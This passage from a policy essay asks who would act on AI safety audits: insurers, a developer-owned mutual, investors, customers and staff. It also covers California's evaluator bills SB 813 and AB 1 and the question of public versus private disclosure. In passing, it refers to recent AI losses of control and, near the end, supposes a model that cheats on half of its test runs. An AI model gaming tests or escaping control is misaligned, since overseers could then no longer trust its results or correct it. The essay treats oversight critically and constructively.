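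At present, insurers are more inclined to stop covering AI. Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude harm from AI because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. Insurers have also asked governments to decide whether such exclusions are allowed. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to read an audit, so *q*, the chance that this audience acts, falls to zero. Better audits could bring some insurers back by giving them figures to work with, but there is no long record of past losses for audits to supply.

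One proposal is for developers to jointly own a mutual insurer that would pay claims from their pooled funds. Suppose five developers share losses equally, and one of them can save $50 million by skipping a precaution. Skipping it adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a $10 billion accident, an expected cost of $100 million. On its own, the developer would take the precaution. In the mutual, it bears only a fifth of the expected cost, or $20 million, so it gains by skipping the precaution, while the other four bear the remaining $80 million.

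The mutual would therefore make carelessness more attractive unless it also inspected its members. But the other four would have $80 million at stake, more than any current audience for AI ratings has, which would give them a reason to insist on a strict inspector. They would want an outside auditor, since none of them would let a rival read its secrets. Still, five members might be too few to cover one $10 billion loss, and all five might prefer an inspector who overlooked the risks they had in common.

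Investors are a less promising audience because they lose money from a harm only when the company has to pay for it, and some may prefer a developer that moves fast. An audit could still reassure them and make it cheaper for a careful company to raise money, since without one a careless company can make the same promises at lower cost.

Business customers have more direct reasons to care. A hospital or bank that relies on a shared audit doesn't need its own experts to examine a model, and if something goes wrong, the audit may help show that the customer took reasonable care. Governments could go further and refuse to buy from developers without an audit. But customers will mostly ask about failures that would hurt them. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its files, and has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

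A developer's own staff can act before anyone outside knows there is a problem. They can refuse to approve a release, tell the government about a danger or leave, and a company that competes for a small number of researchers can't ignore all of them. Staff are also among an auditor's best sources, because interviews can reveal that people don't follow the company's written procedures. Their pay often depends on the company's success, so relying on them alone would be a mistake.

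### California's plan for evaluators inside developers

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws intended to make evaluators more trustworthy. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The first, SB 813, passed the Assembly 67 to 6 (LegiScan, *Independent verification organizations*). It gives a state agency until January 2028, according to CalMatters, to take the required steps on selecting and regulating these bodies, which is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few weeks.

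A more ambitious bill, AB 1, followed on 7 December. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. The office of its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) as a way to strengthen SB 53. The office says it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face, and that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports.

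AB 1 would also:

- make developers assess catastrophic risks before they use a model internally, as well as before they release it;
- require reports of critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk;
- let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident or disclose information about it;
- strengthen protection for whistleblowers.

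AB 1's strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 instead uses annual revenue of $500 million, so AB 1 could reach a well-funded company that has not yet sold anything. AB 1 would also cover models trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's computing threshold, according to *RTFB*, a blog post supporting the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026).

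The bill has just been introduced, and legislators may change or reject it. Mowshowitz reports that the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it. He also lists the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a co-sponsor, though Bauer-Kahan's office names only two advocacy groups as co-sponsors. Bonta does back a separate bill to slow AI development, covered in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

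State assignment would deal with two of the problems above, because a developer could neither choose a lenient evaluator nor punish a strict one by ending its access. But an embedded evaluator who spends years in the same office may come to see the company's difficulties as its staff do. Rotating evaluators between developers would help, although each move would discard some of the knowledge that makes an embedded evaluator useful.

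### The case for letting developers police themselves

Some in the White House would rather leave this to the industry. An official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that companies with dire fears can slow down their own models. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for complex cases.

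This argument has some merit, because developers do know more than any regulator, evaluation methods change quickly, and a law could force everyone to keep using a bad test. Competitors would also be skilled and motivated examiners, although they might exaggerate one another's faults or agree to overlook them.

But a lack of expertise was not why four developers weakened their pledges to pause. Developers in a voluntary system still face competitive pressure, so their ability to slow down is little reason to expect that they will. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary efforts were good but depended only on their goodwill.

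### Does private access replace public disclosure?

An auditor with access to a company's confidential files still needs published documents, because a promise has to be specific before anyone can check whether the company kept it. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside work on AI still measures what models do instead of verifying claims, partly because developers' claims are often too vague to verify. A published framework gives the auditor something to check and lets everyone else see whether the company later weakens it.

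An auditor can also make a published document more useful. METR once read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers still could not see the missing passages, but they no longer had to take the developer's word that the redactions were justified.

The usefulness of an AI rater depends heavily on who receives its reports. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary for everyone else. Journalists, customers and insurers can still use the summary if it states the assurance level, what the auditor examined and what the company refused to show. If only the state receives a report, the arrangement is ordinary regulation, and how well it works depends on the regulator.

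Secrecy would also protect a bad auditor, as it can with private credit ratings. Suppose an evaluator passes a model, and Gray Swan's tests later find that the model cheats in half of its runs. Outsiders would know to ask the evaluator for an explanation only if its verdict had been public.
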